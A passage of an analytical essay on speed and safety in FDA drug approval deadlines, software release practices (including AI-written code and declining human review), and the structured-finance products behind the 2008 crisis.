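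One objection is that difficult drugs take longest to review, so they may pile up at the deadline and would have caused trouble anyway. Carpenter and colleagues controlled for the disease each drug treated, whether it had priority, how many earlier drugs treated the same disease, and how experienced the manufacturer was, and they matched drugs with similar features. They also compared drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved at a comparable stage before 1992, when no deadline was approaching, and got similar results. This answers much of the objection, because drugs that are hard to review should have caused as many problems in the earlier period. The study can't rule out differences that the researchers had no data on, such as a worrying hint in a trial that only the reviewers saw.

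Rushing might do the most damage at the end of a review, when the FDA consults outside experts and settles the wording of the warnings. Some FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that deadlines made them hurry the wording. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely than earlier drugs to go before a committee of outside experts. If rushing at this stage explains the later safety problems, the FDA may have approved the right drugs but left out warnings that a less hurried review would have included. Carpenter and colleagues suggest this as a plausible mechanism but didn't test it.

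### The dispute over the figures

The FDA found errors in the 2008 study. Carpenter admitted that he and his co-authors had missed four or five boxed warnings, but said many were also missing from the FDA's records. According to his corrected figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others.

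These percentages correspond to about 13 and 11 drugs. The ratio between the two groups fell from about 4.5 to 3, but if drugs in both groups had been equally risky, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

The 2012 study covered 337 drugs in its main analysis. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Both estimates are very uncertain, with standard errors that imply ranges of about 1.2 to 9 for warnings and about 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

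Three FDA economists, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, then reanalysed the data in *Time Enough for Safety*. They objected that the 2012 study left out obvious confounding variables and contained several clear errors. When they corrected the data and added the variables they thought were missing, the link between time pressure and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

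Their reanalysis shows that the result depends on choices about which reasonable people disagree, but it doesn't show that deadlines are harmless. So few drugs are withdrawn from the market that a study of a few hundred drugs can easily miss a real effect, especially after the analyst adds more variables. The economists also worked for the agency being criticized, though Carpenter had his own earlier result to defend.

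Evidence from other deadlines makes it more likely that rushing approvals affects safety. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied informal deadlines, such as the end of a month or the approach of a national holiday. Almost 19% of approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than twice the share expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Cohen and colleagues linked drugs approved in such surges to more life-threatening incidents and deaths, particularly the drugs that officials had rushed most. There is less obvious reason for difficult drugs to pile up before Christmas than before a formal deadline, although companies may time their applications around the calendar.

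Downing and colleagues also found that safety problems were nearly twice as frequent among drugs approved close to a deadline. But drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half as many problems as the rest, perhaps because strong applications are quicker to review. The evidence as a whole suggests that approvals close to a deadline are probably riskier, though by less than the first study reported, and that quick reviews are not dangerous in themselves.

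Comparisons between periods are weaker evidence. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) found that for every 100 drugs approved after the 1992 law, there were 26.7 new boxed warnings or withdrawals within sixteen years, compared with 21.2 for drugs approved before it. This comparison does not establish that faster approval caused the difference, because the FDA may also have become better at detecting harm or readier to warn about it.

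### What slow approval costs

A slow review harms the patients who would have benefited from the drug. If a drug would prevent 6,000 deaths a year, about 500 more people die for each month it is delayed. Doctors do not report these deaths to the FDA as drug reactions, since the patients never took the drug. The Mercatus Center, a research group that favours free markets, argues that the cost of getting approval also leads companies to develop fewer drugs.

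Two economic studies from 2008 supported the faster reviews. Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang found no sign that faster reviews led to more reports of serious drug reactions. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs under the 1992 law had saved well over 100,000 years of life, while at most about 56,000 had been lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. The estimate of years lost leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with a new warning, and the estimate of years saved depends on how much good the new drugs did, which is hard to measure. But the difference is large enough that the law could easily have done more good than harm.

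Carpenter and colleagues also accepted that the deadlines may have had a net benefit. If haste caused the whole gap in the corrected 2008 figures, the deadlines led to about nine extra drugs with serious safety problems, out of 314 drugs in thirteen years. Many of the other drugs, perhaps most, reached patients sooner. But nine is not a small number, because a single drug can harm thousands of people.

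The FDA could avoid the last-minute rush without returning to the old delays. If it had taken an extra month over each of the 88 drugs it approved near a deadline, the average delay across all 314 drugs would have been only about nine days. That would have been well worth it if the extra month had removed most of the excess risk. Moving the deadline back by a month would probably not have worked, because the rush would have moved with it. The FDA would have needed to be able to finish late without losing money, and in 2008 it began to follow the deadlines less strictly.

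Some people who had demanded faster approval later had doubts. Carpenter and colleagues quote an AIDS activist who regretted helping to release toxic drugs without rigorous evidence that they worked. This complaint is partly about how much evidence the FDA asks for, which is separate from how quickly it reviews that evidence.

### The national priority voucher

In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme, under which it aims to decide on selected drugs within one to two months of a final application, instead of the usual 10 to 12. Companies submit their manufacturing details and draft label at least 60 days before the final application, so some of the time saved comes from starting work before the review period begins. Specialists then discuss the application at a one-day meeting instead of passing it from office to office. The FDA can take longer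 if the results are ambiguous or the review is especially complex.

The first four approvals all came within two months, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* (2026). They were unusually easy cases in one respect, because doctors already had experience with the drugs. One was a higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, and another was a combination of two existing drugs for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The third was an antibiotic the FDA first approved in 2002, and the fourth was a lung cancer drug that some patients could already get.

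Later approvals were for less familiar products. The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists the first approval of a new molecule on 1 April 2026, followed by gene therapies for a form of deafness and for young children with sickle cell disease. In July the FDA approved the first pill of its type for high cholesterol. Patients with advanced cancer may reasonably accept an unknown risk for a chance of living longer. But millions of people who feel well may take a cholesterol drug for decades, so a harm too rare to appear in trials could still affect thousands.

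The myeloma combination is the best argument for the programme. It reduced the risk of death by 54% in a large trial, so patients with few other options had a lot to gain from getting it months earlier. The FDA also says it applies the same safety and effectiveness standards as in ordinary reviews.

Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School told the Associated Press that the FDA could not do its usual detailed review in one or two months, and that there was no scientific precedent for trying. Reviews in the 1950s were nearly as quick, but Congress tightened them after thalidomide. The Associated Press article *Legal questions swirl around FDA's new expedited drug program* also reports that managers told some staff reviewing an anti-obesity pill that they could skip certain regulatory steps.

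Public Citizen's *The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program* (2026) calls the timetable dangerously short. The consumer group cites a finding that drugs approved through the FDA's existing fast routes have 48% more safety-related label changes than other drugs. This is weak evidence about the vouchers, because some of those routes let companies submit less evidence, which could explain the whole difference. A better argument is that the FDA lost 3,859 employees in 2025, so a shrinking staff was asked to review voucher drugs faster. The 1992 law also shortened reviews, but it paid for more reviewers.

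Critics also object to how the FDA chose the drugs. Its priorities included lower prices and American manufacturing, neither of which makes a drug safer or easier to review. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* points out that Congress never specifically authorised the programme and that the selection process was opaque. Officials who have promised a company a quick answer as part of a political deal may find it harder to tell reviewers to take their time.

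In practice the deadline was flexible. By January 2026 the FDA had delayed two reviews, partly because of safety concerns that included a patient's death. It also took four months to refuse bitopertin, a drug for a rare blood disorder, according to BioSpace's *Boehringer Wins Speedy Lung Cancer Approval Under Commissioner’s Priority Program* (2026). If reviewers can miss the target when they are worried, the target should cause less of the last-minute rush that Carpenter and colleagues described.

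By November 2026 the programme seemed to be ending. BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*, citing Reuters, says the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs. It had awarded none since Commissioner Marty Makary, who started the programme, left in May, and although companies could still apply, their applications did not progress. The FDA said work on the programme was continuing. Nine products were still waiting and might return to the standard timetable, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* (2026).

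Nobody will know for years whether these quick reviews were less safe. Based on figures from Lasser and colleagues, a new drug has very roughly a 10% chance of receiving a boxed warning or being withdrawn within seven years. At that rate, about one of the twelve drugs would be expected to have such a problem, compared with two or three if the vouchers doubled the risk. But even at the normal risk, there is about an 11% chance that three or more would. Several of the twelve approvals were for new uses or doses of familiar drugs, which makes a fair comparison harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk, researchers would have to follow about 200 drugs approved with vouchers and 200 approved without them for seven years.

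## Release frequency and reliability in software

A drug stays the same after approval, but engineers at a large website may release new versions of its software hundreds of times a day. Many of them believe frequent releases make the site more reliable, the opposite of what one would expect from the rush to order reactors.

### Why frequent releases could be safer

Suppose a company makes 100 changes to its software each month and releases them all on the last day. If the software fails, any of the 100 changes could be the cause, or some combination of them. Even if each test rules out half of the remaining changes, engineers need about seven tests to find the cause. If they release each change separately, the latest one is the most likely cause of a failure, and whoever wrote it probably still remembers it.

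Companies that release often also run automated tests, which block a change if it breaks something that used to work. In a staged rollout, engineers then give the change to perhaps 1% of users, monitor their error rates, and widen the release only if nothing goes wrong. If something does, they restore the previous version, which is called a rollback. They can do this before they know the cause, so users don't have to wait for an investigation. Grounding an aircraft also protects people before the cause is known, but it takes the aircraft out of service, while a rollback lets people keep using the software.

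An invented example shows how much service these safeguards can preserve. One company makes a single release a month, which has a 30% chance of failing, and a failure cuts off all users for four hours. Its users lose an average of 72 minutes of service a month. Another company makes 100 releases a month, of which 3% fail, but each failure cuts off only a tenth of users and lasts 20 minutes. It has ten times as many failures, but its users lose an average of about six minutes a month. If its failures also cut off everyone for four hours, they would lose 12 hours.

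### Error budgets

Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) reports that roughly 70% of outages came from changes to a running system. Making no changes would prevent most of those outages, but users would get no new features or security fixes. Google handles this tradeoff with an error budget, an amount of failure that a team agrees to tolerate.

A service with a target of working 99.9% of the time can fail for about 43 of the 43,200 minutes in 30 days. Developers can release as often as they like until failures have used up those 43 minutes. After that, they release only urgent fixes until the service is back within its target. The second company in the example would use about six minutes a month. A single failure at the first would use up more than five months' allowance.

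The rule automatically slows change when recent experience has been bad, which few of the industries described so far do. It can also be used to work out when people are too slow to be the safeguard. A target of 99.99% allows just over four minutes of downtime a month, and an engineer may have barely read the alert in that time, so the rollback has to be automatic.

An error budget counts every minute of failure equally, so two weeks without failures can offset an afternoon of them. That is reasonable for a video site but not for a ventilator. The budget also counts only the failures that monitoring detects, and a bank's website that promptly shows customers the wrong balance may be recorded as working normally.

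### What the surveys found

The best-known evidence that speed and reliability go together comes from DORA, a research programme that began surveying software workers in 2014 and became part of Google Cloud in 2018. It originally used four measures:

- how often a team deploys software (puts it into use)
- how long a finished change takes to get there
- what share of changes cause a failure that needs fixing
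- how long the team takes to restore service after a failure

DORA's researchers grouped respondents with similar answers. In the 2019 report, the "elite" group deployed 208 times as often as the lowest group, had one-seventh the failure rate per change, and restored service 2,604 times as fast. According to the trade-press article *DORA 2025 Faster But Are We Any Better* (2025), findings like these overturned the belief that faster releases are sloppier.

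Taken literally, the 2019 figures mean that elite teams had a lower failure rate per release but about 30 times as many failures as the lowest group, because they made so many more changes. Their total downtime was still only about a ninetieth as long. The figures are less precise than they look, since respondents chose from broad ranges such as "between once per month and once every six months".

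The sample was not random either. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim explain in *Accelerate* (2018) that for the early surveys they invited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the invitation on. People enthusiastic about frequent releases were probably more likely to answer. Respondents also estimated their own failure rates, and a team with poor monitoring may report few failures because it misses most of them.

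Even if the answers are accurate, frequent releases may not be what makes software reliable. Good automated tests and a well-organised program let a team release often and also break things less. A weaker team that copied only the frequency might break things more often. Teams that release more often also don't always have lower failure rates. In the 2024 report, teams that deployed between daily and weekly had a failure rate of 20%, compared with 10% for teams that deployed between weekly and monthly.

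DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 people. By then DORA had added a fifth measure, the share of deployments that were unplanned repairs. About 38% of respondents said that more than 16% of their changes degraded the service, so failure is common in this industry. The researchers sorted teams into seven types, this time also using answers about burnout, product quality and other matters. Two types, which together included 40% of respondents, were both fast and stable.

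DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability is a myth, and these teams do show that a team can have both. But another 15% of respondents were on stable teams that released more slowly than most, so slow releases are not necessarily unsafe. The report also cites a third type of team as a warning about speed without stability, although it describes those teams as releasing slowly.

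### Firefox and Facebook

In 2011, Mozilla switched from releasing major versions of its Firefox browser about a year or more apart to releasing one every six weeks. The change was abrupt enough for researchers to compare the periods before and after. Foutse Khomh and colleagues (2012), in *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, found that with faster releases, users did not experience significantly more bugs after a release and developers fixed bugs faster, but the browser crashed sooner after people started it.

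Mika Mäntylä and colleagues found that testers ran more tests per day under the rapid schedule but covered fewer of the browser's functions. Daniel da Costa and colleagues (2016) studied 72,114 resolved issues, including bugs and requested features, and found that finished changes took a median of 50 days longer to reach users under rapid releases. The feedback lag can therefore grow even if programmers work faster, because users don't benefit from a repair until it is released.

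Firefox is good evidence that software can be released much more often without becoming noticeably worse. It is weaker evidence that frequent releases make software better, because the browser, the web and Mozilla's competitors were all changing at the same time, and there was no second Firefox on the old schedule for comparison.

*Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (Tony Savor and colleagues, 2016) describes two companies that released small changes all day. Facebook's engineering staff grew 20-fold and its code 50-fold without any decline in productivity or quality. The number of critical problems caused by deployments stayed roughly constant as deployments became more frequent, so the rate per deployment fell. Several of the researchers had worked at the companies, and a study of two successful firms can't show how often others failed with the same approach. OANDA is still an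 interesting case because it runs a currency trading platform, where a software fault can quickly cost money.

### When AI writes the code

Programmers can now produce changes much faster by having AI write them, which tests whether the safeguards can keep up. DORA estimated in 2024 that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput (the speed and volume of changes) and 7.2% more instability. In 2025, when 90% of respondents used AI at work, heavier users had higher throughput but also more instability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he was not surprised that speed improved before stability, because there is always pressure to move faster.

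DORA tested whether instability does less harm when programmers use AI more, since AI might also help them fix things quickly. It found that instability hurt product performance and worsened burnout just as much among heavier AI users. The survey can't show that AI caused the instability, because it compares people at a single time and its measure of AI adoption combines how much they use AI with how much they trust it.

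These results are also already old. In mid-2025, 61% of respondents had never used an AI agent that changes code without direct oversight. Circei, who runs a company that sells similar measurements, reports in *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (2026) that there will be no 2026 survey. DORA did publish a report in 2026 on the financial returns from AI coding. @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026) summarises DORA's warning that testing and approval become bottlenecks when individual programmers speed up.

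A newer survey, described in TechRadar's *AI has slashed coding time in 2026, but it’s sacrificed software stability* (2026), found that 69% of very frequent AI users regularly had deployment problems with AI-written code. The writer works for Harness, which sells deployment tools. The survey also found that 45% of very frequent users released at least daily, compared with 15% of occasional users, so very frequent users would have problems more often even if each release were equally safe.

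Company records avoid the problem of self-reporting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the main program.

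| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes ("reverts") fell slightly, even though output doubled. Reverts per developer still rose by about 40%, while all pull requests per developer rose by about 80%. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these repaired old faults or new ones.

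They interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and warn that reverts miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code. That seems right, since a revert requires somebody to notice a fault and choose to undo the change. If people read less of the code, they may notice fewer faults, which could keep the revert rate low. The merge rate has a similar weakness, because more lenient reviewers will merge more.

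Human review may also be declining elsewhere. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests written by people with AI were closed without an explicit review, and that contributors who didn't own the code got less scrutiny than core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI projects, pull requests with traces of AI were typically about eight percentage points less likely to have a human review. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so much of it may come from a few prolific accounts.

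### Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

Two well-known failures happened at companies that had some of the usual safeguards but not the one they needed.

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares. In late July 2012 its staff set out to install new trading software on eight servers, a few at a time. According to a 2013 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a technician missed one server, and nobody checked. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on an old function, which was still on the missed server. When the market opened on 1 August, the switch turned on the old function and the server began sending orders. It didn't stop because years earlier programmers had moved the code that counted how many shares it had already bought or sold.

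Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the messages weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Engineers then tried to roll back the update by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which left all eight running the old function and increased the losses. Rolling back is safe only if the old version still works under the new conditions.

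CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, so a crash in it can stop the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a small file describing new kinds of attack. The file used 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20 and crashed when it tried to read the last one. Earlier files of the same type had worked because none had needed the 21st piece. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking tool let the file through.

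| | Knight Capital | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the company stopped the fault | 45 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Damage | Over 4 million unintended trades and a loss of more than $460 million | About 8.5 million computers crashed, by Microsoft's estimate |
| Average speed of damage | About $10 million a minute | About 109,000 computers a minute |
| Main missing safeguards | A check that every server had the same software; an automatic limit on total trading | A staged rollout; a check that the program had all the information it needed |

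Both companies stopped their faults in less than 80 minutes, whereas regulators took four and a half months to ground the 737 MAX after its first crash. But the software faults had already caused damage before they were stopped. By withdrawing the file, CrowdStrike protected only the computers that had not yet received it. The others kept crashing as they restarted, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. About 97% were working again six days later.

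If CrowdStrike had staged the rollout and sent the file to 1% of the affected computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company already staged updates to its main program and let customers stay a version or two behind. It sent the attack descriptions to everyone at once, partly because customers need protection from new attacks quickly. A delay of a few hours would have left customers exposed for longer, but crashing 8.5 million computers was worse. The company seems to have treated the file as too minor a change to need the same care.

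After the failure, CrowdStrike added the missing check, began releasing these files in stages too, and gave customers more control over when they receive them. Microsoft started work to let security products run outside the core of Windows, where a crash would do less harm. Knight needed a $400 million rescue within days and merged with a rival the next year, and the SEC fined it $12 million. In 2014 the SEC adopted rules on testing and managing critical systems, but they apply mainly to exchanges and other large trading venues, not to most brokers.

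OANDA's experience suggests that frequent releases aren't inherently reckless in finance. Knight's release introduced a new function that went live on every server at once, and it was not part of a rapid stream of small changes. Technicians had copied the files over several days, but no customer orders used the function during that time, so nobody learned anything from the gradual rollout.

### Software that controls machines

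Web companies can learn from a staged rollout because their services are used so heavily. If a service handles 100 million requests a day, 1% of them is a million, and a fault that occurs once in 500,000 requests will appear about twice a day. If airlines tried an update on 1% of their 35 million annual flights, a fault that occurred once in 500,000 flights would appear only about every 17 months. The rollout would catch common faults but not the rare ones that matter most in aviation, for the reasons Littlewood and Strigini gave.

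Medical software can also cause harm that restoring the old version can't undo, whereas a failed web page can be reloaded. From 1985 to 1987 the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses to at least six people, several of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner (1993) found that its makers had reused software from earlier machines but left out the mechanical safeguards that had hidden the software's faults. One Texas hospital treated more than 500 patients without an overdose before two others received overdoses within a month, so the early stages of a rollout there would probably not have revealed the danger.

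Rollbacks can be harder too. Engineers can't replace an aircraft's software in flight, and regulators may have to reapprove the old version if the equipment around it has changed. Customers may also be slow to install updates on medical and industrial equipment, so several versions may stay in use for years.

Some of the web companies' methods still work in these fields. Engineers can run a new version alongside the old one on the same information and compare the two versions' decisions, without letting the new one control anything. This can reveal many faults at no risk to patients or passengers. It can't show how doctors or pilots will react when the new version takes over, and pilots' reactions were much of the trouble with cockpit automation.

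## Financial products that spread before their risks were understood

Knight Capital stopped its faulty software within an hour, but it can take years to find out that a financial product is dangerous. A borrower who can't afford a mortgage may keep up the payments until the interest rate rises or she loses her job. By then the lender has often collected its fee and sold the loan.

Good years are also weak evidence of safety. A product with a 5% chance each year of losing most of its investors' money has a 60% chance of going ten years without such a loss. If a thousand funds hold it over the same ten years, they still provide only ten years of evidence, because the loss would hit them all at once, as in any common-cause failure.

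A financial product can also become riskier because people trust it, unlike a mechanical part such as a valve seal. When investors trust a type of loan, lenders make more of those loans, often to weaker borrowers, but the product keeps its name and its past record. American mortgage securities had all of these problems before 2008.

### How banks made safe securities from risky loans

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains structured finance with an example of two bonds. Each bond has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. A bank pools the bonds and sells two claims on the pool, called tranches, that promise $1 each. The junior tranche takes the first loss, so it pays nothing if either bond defaults, while the senior tranche pays unless both default.

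If each bond's chance of default is p and the correlation between defaults is ρ, the chance that both default is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

| Correlation between defaults | Chance that the senior tranche fails | Chance that the junior tranche fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 19.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

A bank that assumes no correlation when the true figure is 0.1 underestimates the senior tranche's risk by almost half. Rating agencies had spent a century judging companies one at a time, and correlation doesn't matter for a single company's bonds. Much of their experience didn't carry over to the new securities.

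Junior and middle tranches were hard to sell, so bankers pooled them and divided the new pool into tranches too, creating a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. To see how errors grow, Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting over five years, and the correlation within each pool was 0.2. In each pool the junior tranche absorbed the first 6% of losses, a middle tranche the next 6%, and the senior tranche the rest. Coval and colleagues then pooled the 40 middle tranches and divided that pool in the same way. The table leaves out the pluses and minuses in credit ratings. AAA is the highest grade, and anything below BBB counts as speculative.

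| Tranche | Rating as assumed | Correlation 0.4 | Default chance 7.5% | Default chance 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, original pool | AAA | A | AAA | A |
| Middle, original pool | BBB | BB | B | CCC |
| Middle, second pool | AAA | B | BBB | Below the scale |

The original senior tranche lost only about 0.01% of its expected payoff when the chance of default was twice the estimate, so the basic invention was fairly robust. But the same error wiped out half the value of an AAA-rated tranche in the second pool. The simulation also understates the risk, because it assumes that defaults in different pools are unrelated.

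### Fast growth on a short record

Subprime loans, which go to borrowers with poor credit, grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, or 22% of new American mortgages. Coval and colleagues report that issues of structured securities rose from $25–40 billion a quarter for most of 2005 to about $100 billion at the peak in 2006–07. The repackaging of tranches grew fastest. Collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) backed by other structured securities made up 2.6% of all CDOs by value in 1998 and 55% in 2006.

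Bankers assembled the first collateralized debt obligation (CDO) from corporate bonds in 1987. Later they mixed mortgages with aircraft leases, mobile-home loans and mutual-fund fees, and several of these did badly around 2002. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official US report on the crisis, says many bankers, investors and rating agencies decided that managers couldn't be experts in so many fields, so they concentrated on mortgages, which had a good record. This fix addressed a plausible cause of the failure, but it removed much of the diversification the product relied on.

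As the market grew, it also lost the people best able to judge the loans. In the 1990s, insurance companies bought many of these mortgage securities, and specialist bond insurers analysed the deals. CDO managers, who earned fees on the volume they managed, then outbid them. The commission quotes an analyst who said the new buyers were derivatives people, mostly without experience of mortgages or property.

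The ratings depended on how house prices would behave, and American prices had risen more or less continuously since the Second World War. Sixty years without a deep national fall show only that the yearly chance of one is below about 5%, by the rule of three. Analysts had even less experience of subprime loans, which had rarely gone through flat or falling prices.

In March 2007, staff at the rating agency Fitch told an investment firm that their model for rating mortgage securities assumed home prices would rise slowly, as they had for the past 50 years. They said the model would break down completely if prices fell by 1–2% a year for an extended period, and that the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches.

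In the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Key Excerpts from FCIC Staff Interview of Roger Stein*, the head of Moody's modelling group explains that the company made its model more pessimistic because historical data gave losses his colleagues thought too low. The model ran 1,250 economic scenarios for each pool of loans, and Moody's took the loss in the worst one and multiplied it by more than two. These scenarios added no years of experience to the data. Stein said the data gave no guidance on extreme losses, so the company chose the multiplier to match its analysts' expectations.

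By early 2004, analysts at S&P, the other large agency, had found that their model underestimated the risk of some subprime loans, but the company did not adjust it until March 2005. A delay of about a year would be short in aviation, but lenders were making hundreds of billions of dollars of such loans a year.

The rating agencies corrected their ratings suddenly. In the first two weeks of July 2007, according to the Center for Public Integrity, they still gave investment-grade ratings to more than 2,000 mortgage bonds and CDOs. On 10 July, Moody's downgraded $5.2 billion of mortgage bonds. On one day in January 2008, according to the Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, S&P downgraded or put under review over 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs. Of 30 AAA tranches of asset-backed CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 fell to junk. An index of BBB-rated subprime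 securities, issued at close to 100 cents on the dollar in early 2007, was worth about five cents by August 2008.

### A model of neglected risks

*Neglected risks, financial innovation, and financial fragility* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2011) presents a model in which a new product can cause a crisis even if nobody borrows to buy it. The model's two unusual assumptions are that investors want completely safe payments and that neither investors nor banks think about certain unlikely outcomes.

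Suppose a risky project will pay $150 if the economy grows, $90 in a downturn and $60 in a recession, the least likely outcome. Investors want more government bonds than are available, so a bank sells claims on the project, promising $1 for each. If everyone considers all three outcomes, the bank can sell 60 safe claims. If everyone forgets about the recession, it sells 90 at the price of a safe bond.

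Then some mildly bad news makes a recession more likely than a downturn, so people start thinking about a recession. They realise that 90 claims would have to share $60, leaving about 67 cents each. Investors who want complete safety all try to sell. The banks are willing to buy, but they have less money than the investors, so the price falls sharply. This can happen without a recession. If the bank had sold only 60 claims, the same news would have done no harm.

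The amount sold therefore matters as much as the flaw in the product. Selling only a small amount would have revealed the neglected risk while losses were still small, much as a staged rollout does. The model also explains why a small piece of news can have a large effect. *Neglected Risks*, a later paper by Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, adds that a run of good news makes people overconfident, so they ignore the first few bad signs and then change their minds all at once.

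A model can show that neglect would be enough to cause such a crisis, but not that it did. Gennaioli and colleagues cite research showing that few Wall Street professionals expected house prices to fall so fast. Some people did worry, though. An S&P employee quoted in Insurance Journal (2011) compared watching the mortgage market to watching a hurricane move slowly up the coast. Moody's had considered a severe case, but made it too mild. Both agencies seem to have underestimated the danger more than they overlooked it.

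### Earlier lessons that did not transfer

Portfolio insurance, popular in the 1980s, was a rule for selling stock futures as the market fell, so that a pension fund could limit its losses. It worked when one fund used it, but not when many did at once. By October 1987 funds were using it to protect some $60–90 billion of shares. On 19 October they all had to sell as the market fell, which pushed prices down further and triggered more selling. The Dow Jones index fell 22.6% that day, though portfolio insurers were only some of the sellers. Exchanges responded sensibly with circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large fall and so loosen what Perrow would have called tight coupling.

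Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund whose partners included two Nobel laureates in economics. In early 1998 it had under $5 billion of its own capital and over $120 billion in assets. It relied on many bets that had seemed unrelated, but after Russia defaulted in August, frightened investors sold risky assets everywhere and the bets lost money together. Fourteen banks put $3.6 billion into the fund to prevent a disorderly collapse.

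Gennaioli and colleagues recount that in the 1980s banks designed mortgage securities that early repayment would barely affect, as long as borrowers behaved as they had in the past. When interest rates fell in the early 1990s, borrowers repaid early at unprecedented rates, and even the best-protected securities lost much of their value.

In all these cases, people used data from calm years to estimate how investments would behave in a panic. The general lesson was hard to turn into a rule, as it was with pilots who lose track of their autopilot's mode, and the practical fixes were narrower. Circuit breakers do nothing for securities that rarely trade. After 1998 banks asked hedge funds for more information and collateral, but in 2007 much of the danger was in AAA securities the banks owned themselves. Congress also exempted most privately traded derivatives from regulation in 2000, only two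 years after the rescue.

### What financial innovation is worth

Thorsten Beck, Tao Chen, Chen Lin and Frank Song (2016) studied the benefits and harms of financial innovation in 32 countries between 1996 and 2010, measuring innovation by how much financial firms spent on research and development. Countries where these firms spent more were better at turning growth opportunities into growth, and industries that depended on outside finance grew faster there. But those industries also had more volatile growth, and banks in those countries were more fragile and lost more in the 2008 financial crisis.

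This evidence is useful because the researchers didn't start from a disaster. But it is only a correlation, and research spending is a poor measure of some innovations. A bank that repackages mortgages may need a few analysts and lawyers but hardly any research budget. The period also includes only one global crisis, so the figures aren't enough to determine whether the faster growth was worth the losses.

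### Whether novelty caused the crisis

Many people think the novelty of the products was a secondary cause of the financial crisis. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission blamed a housing bubble fed by low interest rates, easy credit, little regulation and toxic mortgages, and its majority thought the crisis was avoidable. Three of the four dissenters put more weight on a worldwide credit bubble, and the fourth on government housing policy.

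Cheap credit explains the housing bubble well. The economist Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that foreign demand for safe assets made it profitable to create them. Ireland and Spain also had property crashes, although their banks lost money mostly on ordinary loans, so a country could have a serious crash without collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). But without CDOs, it is harder to explain why a fall in American house prices caused such losses for a Swiss bank like UBS.

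The rating agencies also had an incentive to give high ratings, because the companies that issued the securities paid for them. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* concludes that accurate ratings would have reduced the agencies' profits. One analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The same report describes internal warnings about mortgage fraud and lax lending that the agencies didn't heed. These problems would have been dangerous in any market, but issuers had paid for ratings of ordinary corporate bonds for decades without a comparable failure. A long record of defaults can expose inflated ratings fairly quickly, but a new product has no such record, so optimistic assumptions about it are much harder to disprove.

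Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept large amounts of the supposedly safest tranches. This counts against the theory that bankers knowingly sold bad products to naive buyers, though a trader could profit from a bonus in 2006 even if his bank failed in 2008. Gary Witt, a former managing director at Moody's, thought the rating agencies made convenient scapegoats, and testified that almost every major participant had missed the size of the bubble (Witt 2010). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the banks' losses support his testimony.

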